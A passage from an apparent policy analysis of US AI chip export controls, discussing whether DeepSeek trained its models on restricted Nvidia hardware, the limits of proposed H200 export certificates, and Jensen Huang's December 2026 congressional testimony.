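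The analysis does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek might have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained in December of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

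The analysis also can't confirm that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, because the H800, the H200 and the server version of the H100 all leave the same traces. The V3 result fits DeepSeek's account but would also fit a model trained on restricted H100s.

#### What it means for the letter

Blackwell chips probably saved DeepSeek time, but it may not have needed them to train V4-Pro. The main training run would have needed an estimated 7.9 million H800 hours, or a little over five months on DeepSeek's old cluster. Unemployment Labs assumes the Blackwell run took two to three months. DeepSeek would also have had to fit a model more than twice the size of V3 into the H800's memory, so the real difference in training time may have been larger.

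The stricter H200 certificates Moolenaar proposed would not have stopped DeepSeek from getting access to Blackwell chips. A certificate binds only exporters who apply for a licence, and Unemployment Labs knows of no reported licence for Blackwell exports to China. Whoever gave DeepSeek access to these chips did so outside the licensing process. Stricter certificates could even make Chinese developers keener to find such routes.

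### What Huang told Congress

Moolenaar had a chance to question Huang under oath on 1 December 2026. The session was about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

The leading Democrats on the two House committees also questioned Huang, so the interview had bipartisan support, which the January letter lacked (IANS, *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript*, 2026). Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*, 2026). That would include Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, but it is a general statement of belief and does not address what Nvidia's engineers did.

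The committee highlighted six subjects when it released the interview transcript, and DeepSeek is not among them. If Huang had admitted that his engineers were decisive in training V3, Moolenaar would surely have publicised it. The omission doesn't show that nobody asked about DeepSeek, because the transcript is long, the committee's excerpts mostly concern espionage and Huang's security clearance, and Huang answered "I don't know" 122 times.

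Two of the highlighted answers are relevant to the H200 rule. According to the committee, Huang agreed that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules, and said he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if it was legal. He seems to think the government should decide who may buy and Nvidia should follow the rules. The H200 rule gives part of that decision back to the exporter, which must certify that the buyer is not military.

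Two days later, at the Senate hearing, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents relevant to his committee's inquiry, even those Nvidia might consider tangential. The inquiry is about smuggling and remote access to chips. If the demand also covers Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek in 2024, a second committee could eventually ask for the records that Moolenaar paraphrased.
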